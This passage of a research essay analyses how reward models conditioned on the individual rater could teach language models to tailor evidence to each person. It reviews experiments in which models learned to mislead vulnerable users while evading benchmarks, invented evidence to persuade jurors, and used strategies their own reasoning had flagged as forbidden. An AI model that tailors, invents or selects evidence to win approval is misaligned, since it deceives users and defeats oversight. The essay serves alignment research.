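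This criterion works well for the voters if they draw the right conclusion from learning that the candidate had voted both ways. A loyal supporter might approve anyway, and a rater who takes evidence at face value might not wonder why her answer left out the other quotation. The criterion can also rule out good answers. The vaccine sceptic might resent finding that other people got a shorter, friendlier reply, and withdraw her approval of accurate, relevant evidence.

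In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants noticed when the AI tailored its arguments to them and felt more influenced by it, but their ratings of its correctness, trustworthiness and quality did not detectably change. They never saw what other participants received, so the result bears only on whether knowing about personalisation is enough to change ratings. It suggests that approval may be a poor guide even when people know an answer is personalised.

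This criterion also does not detect misleading evidence that everyone shares. Disclosure would reveal no difference between raters under the best public rule for the pool that is 70 per cent credulous, but the credulous raters still approve most wrong answers.

### Are the rater's beliefs more accurate?

The third criterion depends heavily on the comparison. In the bus timetable example, the tailored quotations pass when compared with a claim that nobody can check, but fail when compared with a genuine quotation that both raters see.

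More accurate beliefs can even lead to worse decisions. The credulous raters in the half-and-half pool, for example, give each answer a 40 per cent chance of being right when only 30 per cent are. The squared difference between a rater's probability and the truth (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), averaged over all answers, measures how inaccurate their beliefs are.

| What credulous raters see | Mean squared error of their beliefs | Answers judged correctly |
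|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.220 | 70.0% |
| Evidence chosen for them ($q = 2/3$) | 0.192 | 53.3% |
| The public evidence ($q = 0.25$) | 0.115 | 82.5% |

The tailored evidence improves their beliefs because a third of the wrong answers come without convincing support, and they can now rule those out. However, it also raises their probability for the remaining answers from 0.4 to 0.5, just enough for them to approve, although only 39 per cent of those answers are right. This arrangement would pass a criterion based on beliefs if the alternative were no evidence.

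The criterion also depends on which beliefs count. A policy could convince the vaccine sceptic of something true by showing her only reassuring studies and omitting a rare side effect. She would then be better informed about the vaccine's overall safety but worse informed about its risks. Fairly chosen evidence can also mislead a reader, because a fair trial can point the wrong way by chance. The criterion therefore has to judge a policy's rule for choosing evidence over many answers, rather than one reader's beliefs after a single answer.

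*Responsible Personalisation* (2026) suggests another approach, in which influence may be acceptable if it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. This fits the four cases fairly well. To apply it, a developer has to know the user's goals, but a fitted user variable mixes them with her beliefs.

The first of these criteria is the easiest to measure, as long as it applies only to evidence on factual questions and allows for stated doubts and for facts about the user that change the right answer.

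### The rater-swap test

The rater-swap test compares the evidence a policy presents when only the rater's profile changes. The tester gives the policy a question, an answer to support and a profile, collects many responses, then repeats this with the same question and answer but a different profile. If changing the profile changes the answer the policy gives when free to choose, the tester should record that separately, because different answers call for different evidence.

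Let $x$ be the question, $a$ the answer, and $t$ and $t'$ the two profiles. A simple measure of how much the evidence $e$ depends on the profile is the total variation distance:

$$D = \tfrac12\sum_{e}\big|P(e\mid x,a,t) - P(e\mid x,a,t')\big|$$

$D$ is 0 if both profiles lead to the same mixture of evidence and 1 if they never lead to the same evidence. If the evidence is classed only as convincing or absent, $D$ is the difference between the two profiles' rates. For wrong answers in the half-and-half pool, the rates are 25 per cent for sceptics and 67 per cent for credulous raters, so $D$ is 0.42.

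$D$ also determines how well an outsider could guess the rater's profile from the evidence. If both profiles are equally common, the best guess is right with probability $(1+D)/2$, or 71 per cent here. With more than two profiles, mutual information can be used instead. In this two-profile example it is 0.13 bits, whereas a full bit would mean that the profile could always be identified from the evidence.

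The measure also works for true quotations. In the migraine example with $\lambda = 1$, $D$ is $0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76$ for the policy that was told the rater's type.

If a policy shows convincing evidence half the time whatever the profile, the rates for two profiles will still differ by chance, by about 13 percentage points on average with 20 responses for each. The tester therefore needs to measure the difference between two batches generated with the same profile as a baseline.

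*ConsistencyAI* (Banyas, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), the closest published test, includes such a baseline. It asked 25 models for five facts on each of 15 topics, using 100 personas, and then repeated one question 100 times with a single persona. The meaning of the responses varied more across personas than within one in 20 of the models, but the people, organisations and other entities named varied more in only 14. The baseline covered just one topic and one persona, so it may not hold for the other topics.

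Measures of similarity in meaning also pick up differences in phrasing. When asked about border security, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave minors simpler answers with analogies, such as comparing border documents to a library card, and this was enough to distinguish those answers from the ones it gave adults. A rater-swap test should first sort the evidence by the factual claims it supports, so that simpler wording does not count as different evidence.

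A test that changes a written user profile may also miss cues in the conversation. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) draws the differences between users from real conversations. Its questions should have the same right answer for every user, and a doctor confirmed this for the symptoms in the medical questions.

### Why right and wrong answers need separate scores

Neither *ConsistencyAI* nor the test based on real conversations checks whether the models' answers are true. For tailored persuasion, this leaves out something important. In the half-and-half pool, the private rules show convincing evidence at the following rates:

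| Answers included | Sceptics | Credulous raters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Wrong answers | 25% | 67% | 42 points |
| All answers, if 30% are right | 47.5% | 76.7% | 29 points |
| All answers, if 90% are right | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4 points |

Because all the tailoring is in the wrong answers, a tester who pooled them with the right answers would find a smaller gap. The gap would shrink further as the policy became more accurate, even though the policy still treated wrong answers the same way.

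Pooling right and wrong answers can also hide tailoring completely. Suppose half the answers are right. Sceptics see convincing evidence for all the right answers and 25 per cent of the wrong ones, while credulous raters see it for 75 per cent of the right answers and 50 per cent of the wrong ones. Both groups see convincing evidence 62.5 per cent of the time, so the pooled gap is zero. Scoring right and wrong answers separately shows that sceptics see it 25 points more often for right answers and 25 points less often for wrong ones. Both rules still persuade, since convincing evidence leaves each rater exactly at her threshold of 1/2.

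The two gaps also mean different things. Tailoring that gives a sceptic stronger genuine evidence for a right answer may be helping her towards the truth, whereas a policy that gives credulous raters convincing evidence for more of the wrong answers is exploiting their trust. A developer can distinguish these cases in a test with known answers, but often not in ordinary user traffic.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separate appropriate from inappropriate tailoring for a related behaviour, agreeing with the user. They put the same message after different contexts, some with a user profile and some without. They also recorded in advance how well supported each claim in the message was, so that agreeing with a valid claim would not count as a fault. Religious and value-based claims had their own category and were not labelled true or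 false. Adding a matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models.

The rates matter as well as the gap. A policy that shows everyone convincing evidence for two thirds of wrong answers has a $D$ of zero, because the rater-swap test detects only tailoring, not misleading evidence that all raters share. The test would also have given a zero in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, which changed the emphasis but kept the evidence the same.

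### Should facts vary with the reader?

Some researchers would object to making the evidence the same for everyone. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, argue that AI systems should reflect the variety of human values, and that training on average preferences treats this variety as noise. They describe three kinds of pluralism. A model can present all the reasonable answers to a question, adopt a particular perspective when steered to it, or give answers that match the distribution of views in a population. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalised reward models under the second kind, steerable pluralism.

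The best pluralist argument about evidence is that no selection of it is neutral. People with different values will consider different sentences of a trial report relevant, so a selection shown to everyone reflects the priorities of whoever trained the model. Kirk and colleagues call this a "tyranny of the crowdworker", and report that five contractors supplied half the feedback data in one early project. On this view, evidence that is the same for everyone may be tailored to a few annotators.

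Opponents reply that a question of fact has the same answer whoever asks it. Yousefi and colleagues summarise this position as "Vary the wrapping, not the contents." Kirk and colleagues accept that personalisation has many benefits but warn that it could reinforce people's biases, leave each person in a separate information bubble and divide society. They propose that governments or international bodies set fixed restrictions, developers add further rules, and users choose within those bounds.

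Banyas and colleagues add that accurate facts can still reinforce a person's existing convictions if a model selects them to fit. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) finds that personalisation can also reduce accuracy, since personalised models sometimes answer factual questions in line with a user's history instead of the truth. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (2025) counts a model as robust only if user preferences, relevant or not, leave its factual accuracy intact. That standard is necessary but too weak for supported answers, since a policy could give everyone the same correct answer and still choose quotations to please each person.

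The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish correct answers, which can be conclusively verified or have overwhelming agreement, from reasonable ones, which have suggestive evidence or significant public support. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) similarly argues that general alignment works well where there is substantial consensus but may fail users on more subjective questions. A voting record can be verified, so this kind of pluralism gives no reason to show two voters different parts of it.

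But the boundary is vulnerable where it relies on agreement, because a false belief about vaccines might have enough public support to count as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest stating how well supported each answer is. They also accept that somebody must decide which attributes may steer a model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, asks whose judgements should define success. A rater-conditioned reward defines it by the judgement of the person reading the answer, for facts as well as tastes.

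The pluralist argument is persuasive that a person's values can make some facts more relevant to her. But those facts may count for or against the answer, so the argument doesn't justify giving her only the favourable ones. If a policy tells a traveller in a hurry that the train is fast, her concern for speed is equally a reason to tell her that it often runs late.

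## Experiments on whether models tailor to the person

The theory predicts that a policy will tailor its evidence if different raters reward different evidence and the policy can tell the raters apart. Most relevant experiments use language models in place of human raters, and each tests only part of the argument.

### Learning to single out a few users

Williams and colleagues were the first to show that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to mislead some users and not others. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training, in rounds. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users, and a second language model rated its replies on the users' behalf. The researchers then trained the chatbot towards the highly rated replies and away from the poorly rated ones.

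In one setting, a user tells a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as drug use. Before training, the chatbot almost always gave sound advice. When every simulated user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned within a few rounds to encourage them and stopped discussing the harmful consequences.

The researchers then mixed exploitable users with users who rewarded good advice. Each user came with a short description, which implied either that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, if they were exploitable, or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while still giving appropriate advice to the rest. In an informal version of the rater-swap test, the researchers gave the trained chatbot two nearly identical conversations that differed only in the description of the user, and it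 gave different advice in each. The result also held when the descriptions separated the two groups by details other than gullibility.

The cues had to be strong, though. If an encouraging reply gains as much reward from an exploitable user as it loses with anybody else, then by Bayes' rule a cue must be more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among the others before encouragement earns more on average than sound advice. The descriptions probably met this standard easily, because the researchers had a different kind written for each group. Real users give weaker cues, but these can add up over a long conversation. Two independent cues would be enough if each were slightly more than seven times as common among exploitable users.

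Two public benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language did not reveal the problem. Scores often hardly moved even when every user in training was exploitable, so the benchmarks were insensitive to this kind of harm. When 2 per cent of therapy users were exploitable, the trained chatbot scored no differently from the original. A benchmark with a realistic mix of users would not help much either, because a change in how a model treats 2 per cent of users can move an average by at most two percentage points.

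Reading the model's reasoning might not expose it either. The researchers asked a chatbot trained with 10 per cent exploitable users to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary training on feedback can make a policy sort people by type and treat them differently, which is one step of the argument. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from user feedback. But the users were all simulated, and the test with 2 per cent covered only the therapy setting. The chatbot also changed the advice itself, which is less subtle than giving everyone the same answer and choosing different quotations to support it.

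### Inventing evidence for a sceptic

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring evidence. It uses 1,221 criminal cases tried between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, each with a fixed list of evidence. A language model playing the prosecutor has three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model, to convict. The prosecutor's reward is the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

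Jurors were either neutral, starting with a 50 per cent probability of guilt, or stubborn, starting with 10 per cent. After 100 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model playing the prosecutor invented evidence in 73 per cent of games against the neutral juror and in almost every game against the stubborn one. With the stubborn juror, the average number of inventions per game rose from about one to more than six, even though the prosecutor was instructed to be honest. In one theft case, for example, it cited surveillance video from a public house.

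This does not necessarily contradict the earlier model, in which a sceptical rater makes the policy more honest, because that rater knows the policy's evidence rule. The juror did not learn from the prosecutor's record, and was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that whatever it revealed was true. The juror was therefore close to the naive rater described earlier, who takes evidence at face value.

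With a naive rater, scepticism only raises the amount of evidence the policy has to supply. Training raised the stubborn juror's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86, and a shift of 0.86 moves its probability of guilt from 0.10 to 0.96. To reach that probability, which is odds of 24 to 1, a juror who starts at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 24, while one who starts at 10 per cent needs a ratio of 216. If the genuine evidence is not that strong, a prosecutor can invent enough to reach the required ratio.

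The stubborn juror's low prior may not explain the whole gap between the two jurors, because that juror was also instructed to update reluctantly and to discount weak arguments heavily. The comparison therefore mixes the effects of prior belief and strictness, which a fitted user variable also cannot separate.

Wei and colleagues also trained a separate prosecutor against each kind of juror. No single policy learned to invent more for sceptics than for others, so the experiment did not produce tailoring. It does show that the two kinds of juror reward different amounts of invention, so a policy trained against both could earn more reward by treating them differently, if it could tell them apart.

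Checking quotations against the list of evidence would have caught the inventions. The study is less informative about the selective use of true evidence, because its scoring does not treat this as a fault. Wei and colleagues sort 42 persuasion strategies into 31 aligned and 11 misaligned ones. The aligned ones include presenting information that confirms a person's existing beliefs, so a prosecutor that chose accurate evidence to suit each juror's prejudices could get a perfect score.

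The researchers also examined which strategies were associated with large changes in belief, using 8,800 games and adjusting for the case, the sender model and the type of prompt. Invention and misrepresentation were among the strategies with the strongest links, but logical argument also did well, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Some of the inventions may have been mistakes, because when the researchers asked prosecutors whether an invented claim was true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising that it was not, even outside the game.

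A language model did the scoring. Human reviewers agreed with 95 per cent of its verdicts on 30 games, but they were reviewing verdicts it had already given, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Training against several kinds of receiver

A policy trained against a varied population has more incentive to adapt. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared senders trained against one kind of receiver with senders trained against a mixture. It used the Old Bailey cases too, but its receivers differed in how they updated their beliefs, not in their priors.

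One of the updating rules, from the economist David Grether, extends the formula used earlier for a rater's log odds. Instead of adding the log likelihood ratio $L$ to her log prior odds $\ell_u$, the receiver ends with

$$\alpha\,\ell_u + \beta\,L$$

A rational receiver has $\alpha = \beta = 1$. One with $\beta$ above 1 overweights evidence, and one with $\alpha$ below 1 underweights her prior. A rational sceptic who has a prior of 0.2 and approves an answer at even odds needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$ she needs a ratio of only 2, so a policy can show her convincing evidence for half of its wrong answers instead of a quarter. A policy could therefore gain from learning how a rater reacts to evidence as well as her prior beliefs.

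The receivers differed greatly. When DeepSeek-V3.1, a large language model, saw the evidence most favourable to the prosecution first, it convicted after the first round in 55.5 per cent of cases if told to update rationally and in 88.0 per cent if told to overreact to evidence. When it had to stay halfway between its prior and the rational answer, it convicted in 6.8 per cent.

For the training comparison, Cheng and colleagues used three small models as senders and rewarded them for changing the receiver's belief. The receiver, GPT-5-mini, started at a probability of 0.5, so its belief could change by at most 0.5. The table gives the average change on 100 cases.

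| Sender | Receivers in the test | Trained on rational receivers only | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mixture | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rational | 0.454 | 0.491 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mixture | 0.397 | 0.443 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Rational | 0.431 | 0.493 |
| Mistral-7B | Mixture | 0.445 | 0.456 |
| Mistral-7B | Rational | 0.500 | 0.476 |

Training on a mixture of receivers made all three senders between 2.5 and 12 per cent more persuasive against a mixture. The Llama and Qwen senders trained this way also persuaded rational receivers better than senders trained only on rational receivers, which suggests that at least part of what they learned was how to persuade receivers in general rather than how to adapt to each one.

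Mistral's sender, by contrast, did much better against receivers who cling to their earlier beliefs, with the change rising from 0.346 to 0.482, but slightly worse against rational ones. A sender that adapted perfectly could have kept its old approach for rational receivers, so this looks more like a single compromise policy used for everybody.

Cheng and colleagues also estimated Grether's parameters for the judges in 446 real court sessions and tested the senders against receivers with those parameters. Training on a mixture raised the average change from 0.257 to 0.440 for Llama and from 0.204 to 0.344 for Qwen, but lowered it from 0.419 to 0.390 for Mistral. Their case studies suggest that the improved senders anticipated counterarguments and used weak evidence more carefully, both of which could help with any receiver.

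Cheng and You's experiment has the same difficulty. The sender could have tailored its message because its prompt included the receiver's prior, but its improvement transferred to other receiver models, which again suggests a general skill rather than tailoring.

Cheng and colleagues also found that, in a game where one model tries to persuade another to give up its money, Claude Sonnet 4 posed little risk to rational receivers but often succeeded against other kinds. A safety test that simulates only one type of person can therefore miss a danger to other types.

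### What a user profile changes in finished models

Developers already give chatbots stored information about their users, so researchers can also change that information and see how finished models respond. The test by Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 3,298 messages designed to get a model to agree when it should not. Each message came from one of 953 synthetic personas. The table shows how the context before a message changed how often models failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

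| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 |
| Her profile, then a long conversation about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| Her profile, then a long conversation in her persona | +3.53 |
| Long conversations containing a persona, but no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| A long conversation about science and mathematics only | −1.45 |

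Showing models somebody else's profile made little difference. The match between the user and the message must therefore matter, since models do not become more agreeable whenever they see a description of a person.

The effect was positive for all 14 models and averaged 7 points, but the average is a poor guide to any particular model because the effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The models also started from very different baselines. Without any profile, they agreed inappropriately in 0.18 to 47.88 per cent of cases.

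The researchers wrote each message to suit its persona, so a matching profile also supplied relevant background. A claim about the user's work or family may seem more believable when the profile fits it, so some of the extra agreement may not be sycophancy. The automated grader could also make mistakes, although it agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92 per cent of 299 responses.

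The result supports the claim that models use what they know about a person to decide how much to agree with that person. It cannot show that a rater-conditioned reward caused this, because the researchers compared finished models without varying their training. The experiment also measured only agreement, so it would miss a model that challenged a false claim in every case but still chose its quotations to suit the reader.

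The same study gives mixed evidence on whether human feedback teaches models to agree. The researchers graded responses in three public datasets of human judgements and found that people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was harmless because it concerned true claims.

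Chatbot Arena, where real users compare answers to their own prompts, looks worse on false claims about morals and relationships: the difference was 23.4 points, against −2.3 in Community Alignment. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. But in HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, the difference for the same claims was only 3.4 points. The datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and topics, so comparing them does not show whether the conjecture is right.

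### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began withdrawing it within days, after the model became noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI (2025) gave its own account in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. Its usual offline tests and trials with users had looked good. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI's pre-release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

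This is useful evidence because it comes from real users of a widely used product. It supports the assumption in Williams and colleagues' experiment that developers may train on user ratings and that those ratings can reward the wrong thing. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can say how much the ratings contributed.

The episode is weaker evidence of tailoring because the complaint was that the model flattered people in general, which a policy can learn to do without telling users apart. OpenAI also reported that information about a user stored in memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues makes it more plausible that memory had this effect in some cases, since a profile alone raised inappropriate agreement in every model they tested.

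### How much personalised messages move people

All this would matter less if personalised messages persuaded people hardly any better than generic ones, and the largest study supports that view. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed a total of 707 political issues with 19 language models. Personalising the conversation added less than one percentage point on average to the change in people's attitudes. Two other methods had much larger effects: training models for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and prompting them to use particular strategies raised it by up to 27 per cent.

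Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than with a human opponent who had none. Without them, GPT-4 was not reliably more persuasive than a human.

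These results conflict less than they appear to. The 81 per cent rise in odds is relative to human debaters, so it includes any advantage GPT-4 has without personal information. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 26 to 161 per cent. A clear effect with personal information and an unclear one without it do not by themselves establish a large difference between the two. The larger study deserves much more weight as evidence of the average effect of personalisation on political attitudes.

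A small average effect also means the policy has only a weak incentive to personalise. Suppose a personalised message earns 0.01 more reward than a generic one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the starting policy writes each kind half the time. The exact solution for the trained policy then gives a personalised message 51 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 0.2$. The share rises much further only if the drift penalty is very weak, reaching 62 per cent at $\lambda = 0.02$.

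But an average can hide a few people on whom personalisation works very well. A gain of half a percentage point across a population could come from 2 per cent of people who each move by 25 points. Training strongly rewards a policy that can identify these people for tailoring its messages to them, as in the therapy experiment. The political studies are therefore stronger evidence that tailoring is not a powerful tool with most people than that it is harmless for everyone.

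Facts about a person's age and politics may also be a poor substitute for what a rater-conditioned reward model learns, because the model is fitted directly to her past approvals, which may reveal more about what convinces her. But the reward models described earlier gained less than two percentage points in predicting real people's choices, so developers may not have much usable information of this kind either.

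The stock-advice experiment by Rahman and colleagues found that personalised presentation can affect a decision. It kept the evidence fixed, so it did not test how much selecting evidence for each person would add to that effect.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies trains one policy on a pooled reward and another on a rater-conditioned reward, then compares the evidence each shows to different people. Cheng and colleagues come closest, because they varied the mix of receivers in training. But they mainly measured change in belief, which a sender can increase while showing everyone the same evidence.

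An experiment could make the comparison directly, using questions with known answers and documents that contain accurate passages on both sides. For each question, the researchers would assign the policy an answer to support, and the assigned answer would be correct 30 per cent of the time. The policy could quote zero to two sentences from the document. A program would reject any quotation that did not match the text, so the policy could only choose what to quote. People who take no part in the training would judge in advance how convincing each passage is.

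Half the raters have a prior of 0.2 and half have a prior of 0.4, as in the pool described earlier. Simulated raters are enough at this stage, and a simple program would be better than a language model because its prior would be known exactly. After each round, the raters learn which answers were right and revise how much they trust convincing evidence. The researchers then refit the reward model to fresh ratings. Without these updates, the experiment would repeat the conditions in which Wei and colleagues' prosecutors invented evidence for a juror who never learned.

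Four versions of the training would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of knowing the rater's type. The table gives the theory's prediction for each under full optimisation. The gap is the difference in how often credulous and sceptical raters see convincing evidence for wrong answers.

| Reward | Does the policy receive the rater's type? | Predicted mean approval | Predicted gap |
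|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No | 47.5% | 0 points |
| Pooled | Yes | 47.5% | 0 points |
| Rater-conditioned | No | 47.5% | 0 points |
| Rater-conditioned | Yes | 62.1% | 42 points |

The most important comparison is between the two policies that receive the type. The other two policies give a baseline for approval and for how many answers raters judge correctly. The pooled reward must not receive the type, because otherwise it could learn different ratings for the two groups and would no longer be pooled.

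The main outcome is the gap for wrong answers, which the rater-swap test can measure. The researchers should also measure this gap before training, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that finished models already respond to profiles. If the gap grows equally under both rewards, the rater-conditioned reward did not cause the increase.

The predicted 42-point gap would be easy to detect, but real training may produce a much smaller one. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gap around a rate of 50 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,570 wrong answers for each type of rater. They would also have to repeat each training version several times, because two runs with the same reward can produce different models.

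Training should also go on long enough for differences to appear. In a separate experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed values they had selected as likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. The two versions' rates of inappropriate agreement differed by 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and by 2.95 after 1,000.

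A second stage would test the trained policies on people. Participants would first estimate how likely an answer was to be right. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant to see quotations chosen for someone with the same prior, quotations chosen for someone with the other prior, or the quotations that the pooled policy shows to everyone. If tailoring works, credulous participants should approve more wrong answers when the quotations were chosen for credulous people than when they were chosen for sceptics. If approval is the same in both groups, the distinction the policy has learned does not affect real raters.

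## Training designs that remove the reward for tailored evidence

A developer can train a policy to avoid tailoring evidence despite the reward for doing so, or remove that reward. Most remedies that researchers have tested take the first approach, and they have worked poorly.

### Remedies that leave the reward in place

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies on the chatbots that had learned to exploit some of their simulated users. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, but it improved the chatbots' scores on public benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those scores would have underestimated the problem. The second was to have another model filter out harmful conversations before training. This helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned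 subtler behaviour that the filter was more likely to miss.

A model's earlier safety training also gives some protection. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three settings adapted from the same experiments. They found that a model keeps some of its safe habits if it learns only from its own responses, because it seldom produces harmful ones that training could reinforce. Training on responses from other sources can remove this protection. Larger models exploited users less in the therapy setting but more in the other two, so developers cannot assume that a larger model will be safer.

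Wei and colleagues compared more remedies on the prosecutor models that had learned to invent evidence. Telling the models which strategies were acceptable reduced misaligned ones by 6 to 14 per cent at the start, and fine-tuning them on clean examples reduced them by up to 45 per cent. Both effects faded once training rewarded only the change in the juror's belief. In some cases a model correctly identified the forbidden strategies in its written reasoning, then used them in its argument anyway. Training the models to recognise invented claims made them nearly perfect at spotting such claims, but barely changed how often they used misaligned strategies.

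Penalising each misaligned strategy in the reward had a lasting effect. Combined with guidance, the penalty cut the number of misaligned strategies by more than half over 200 training steps, although the prosecutor's persuasiveness rose by only about 27 per cent. Adding clean examples written by a stronger model gave the best trade-off. Misaligned strategies then fell by 72 per cent and persuasiveness rose by 31 per cent for the smaller of two prosecutors, while the larger saw a 61 per cent fall and a 49 per cent rise.

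These results support changing the reward. But the penalty applies only to strategies that the auditing model classifies as misaligned, and these do not include choosing true evidence to suit a particular juror.

### A random rater for the evidence

The simplest change is to separate the person who receives the answer from the person who scores its evidence. The policy still answers a particular user, and may have a lot of information about her, but a rater drawn at random from the pool judges the evidence. Let $h$ again stand for everything the policy receives besides the prompt, and let $v$ be the random rater. Since $v$ does not depend on $h$, the average reward becomes

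$$\bar r(x,h,y) = \sum_v P(v)\, r(x,y,v)$$

The right-hand side does not contain $h$, so the same evidence earns the same reward whoever the user is.

This restores the public optimum in the pool that is half sceptical and half credulous. Suppose the policy identifies a credulous user and could give her the weaker evidence.

| Evidence rule for a credulous user | Approval if she scores it herself | Approval if a random rater scores it |
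|---|---|---|
| $q = 0.25$ | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| $q = 2/3$ | 76.7% | 38.3% |

Weak evidence earns the policy more when a user who isn't sceptical scores it herself. If a random rater scores it instead, half the possible raters are sceptics who reject weak evidence, so the policy does better with $q = 0.25$. The same calculation applies when the user is a sceptic, so the policy's best rule is to use $q = 0.25$ for everybody.

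The table assumes that raters can see how strong the evidence is. If they go only by average reliability, the policy could set $q$ at 0 for sceptical users and 0.5 for credulous ones. Raters would see an average of 0.25 and approve 47.5 per cent of answers, as before, so tailoring would not change the policy's reward. To make tailoring reduce the reward, the developer could tell raters which group of users an answer was for, so they could judge the reliability of each group's evidence separately.

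Using a random rater also does not remove tailoring that the starting policy already does. If the policy quotes trial statistics to one group 60 per cent of the time and to another 40 per cent, and the rater pool likes trial statistics and other evidence equally, those rates stay the same after training. This matters because finished models already respond to user profiles.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, came close to testing this design. They trained a small model on pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention. One of their methods, Reward Symmetrization, scores each response under both prompts and averages the results:

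$$\tfrac12\big[r(x,y) + r(x',\tilde y)\big]$$

Here $x'$ is the other prompt, and $\tilde y$ is the response with words such as "she" and "he" changed to match. The average is the expected reward if a coin toss decided which prompt the reward model received. The method reduced stereotypes and differences in tone and substance, but the model also began adding paragraphs of irrelevant commentary about race or gender. Demir and colleagues suspect that the reward model scored this commentary highly under both prompts. A random judge has the same limitation, because it still rewards anything that pleases everyone, even though it removes the reward for pleasing one group.

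The design also requires paying the random raters. A developer could instead score each output with the reward fitted to a random member of the pool, but a frozen reward model scores evidence at face value, and the developer would still need fresh ratings.

### When the prompt reveals the user's type

A policy may be able to work out who it is talking to without a stored profile. Williams and colleagues tested this by removing the profile. When the first message made the user's type hard to detect, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart in a one-turn conversation, but had no trouble with two turns. In another version, both types of user started from identical information. The chatbot still learned to probe for the difference, and behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and 20 per cent of those with others. In two of Eshuijs and colleagues' settings, the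 model had only the style of the user's message to go on, and still exploited users selectively.

The objection defeats a design that only hides the profile, but it does not defeat random scoring, because the user does not score the evidence. The formula above holds even if $h$ identifies her perfectly, so it still holds if the policy can recognise a credulous user from her first sentence.

Random scoring can still fail if raters put themselves in the user's place. A rater who reads "What are the drug companies hiding about this?" might approve the evidence she thinks the user wants, and some developers ask annotators to judge as if they had written the prompt. The user's type then influences the reward through the rater's guess. A partial solution is to give raters a neutral version of the question that keeps any specific doubt, such as a worry that the trials were too short, but removes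 signs of what the user hopes to hear.

### Separate rewards for taste and for evidence

Random raters are bad judges of whether an answer suits a particular user. A lay rater might mark down the dosing figures that a nurse needs. The second design therefore splits the reward:

$$R(x,y,u) = f(x,e) + s_u(x,y)$$

A common standard $f$ scores the evidence $e$, and the user's own reward model $s_u$ scores style and fit with her values.

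Because $s_u$ scores the whole answer, including the evidence, it can still reward tailoring. In the migraine example, users favour either trial statistics or a doctor's account. Suppose that the common standard rates the two equally and that $s_u$ keeps a tenth of the original preference, giving +0.1 for the user's favourite passage and −0.1 for the other. The policy then shows the user's favourite 55 per cent of the time at $\lambda = 1$, and 73 per cent under the stronger optimisation at $\lambda = 0.2$.

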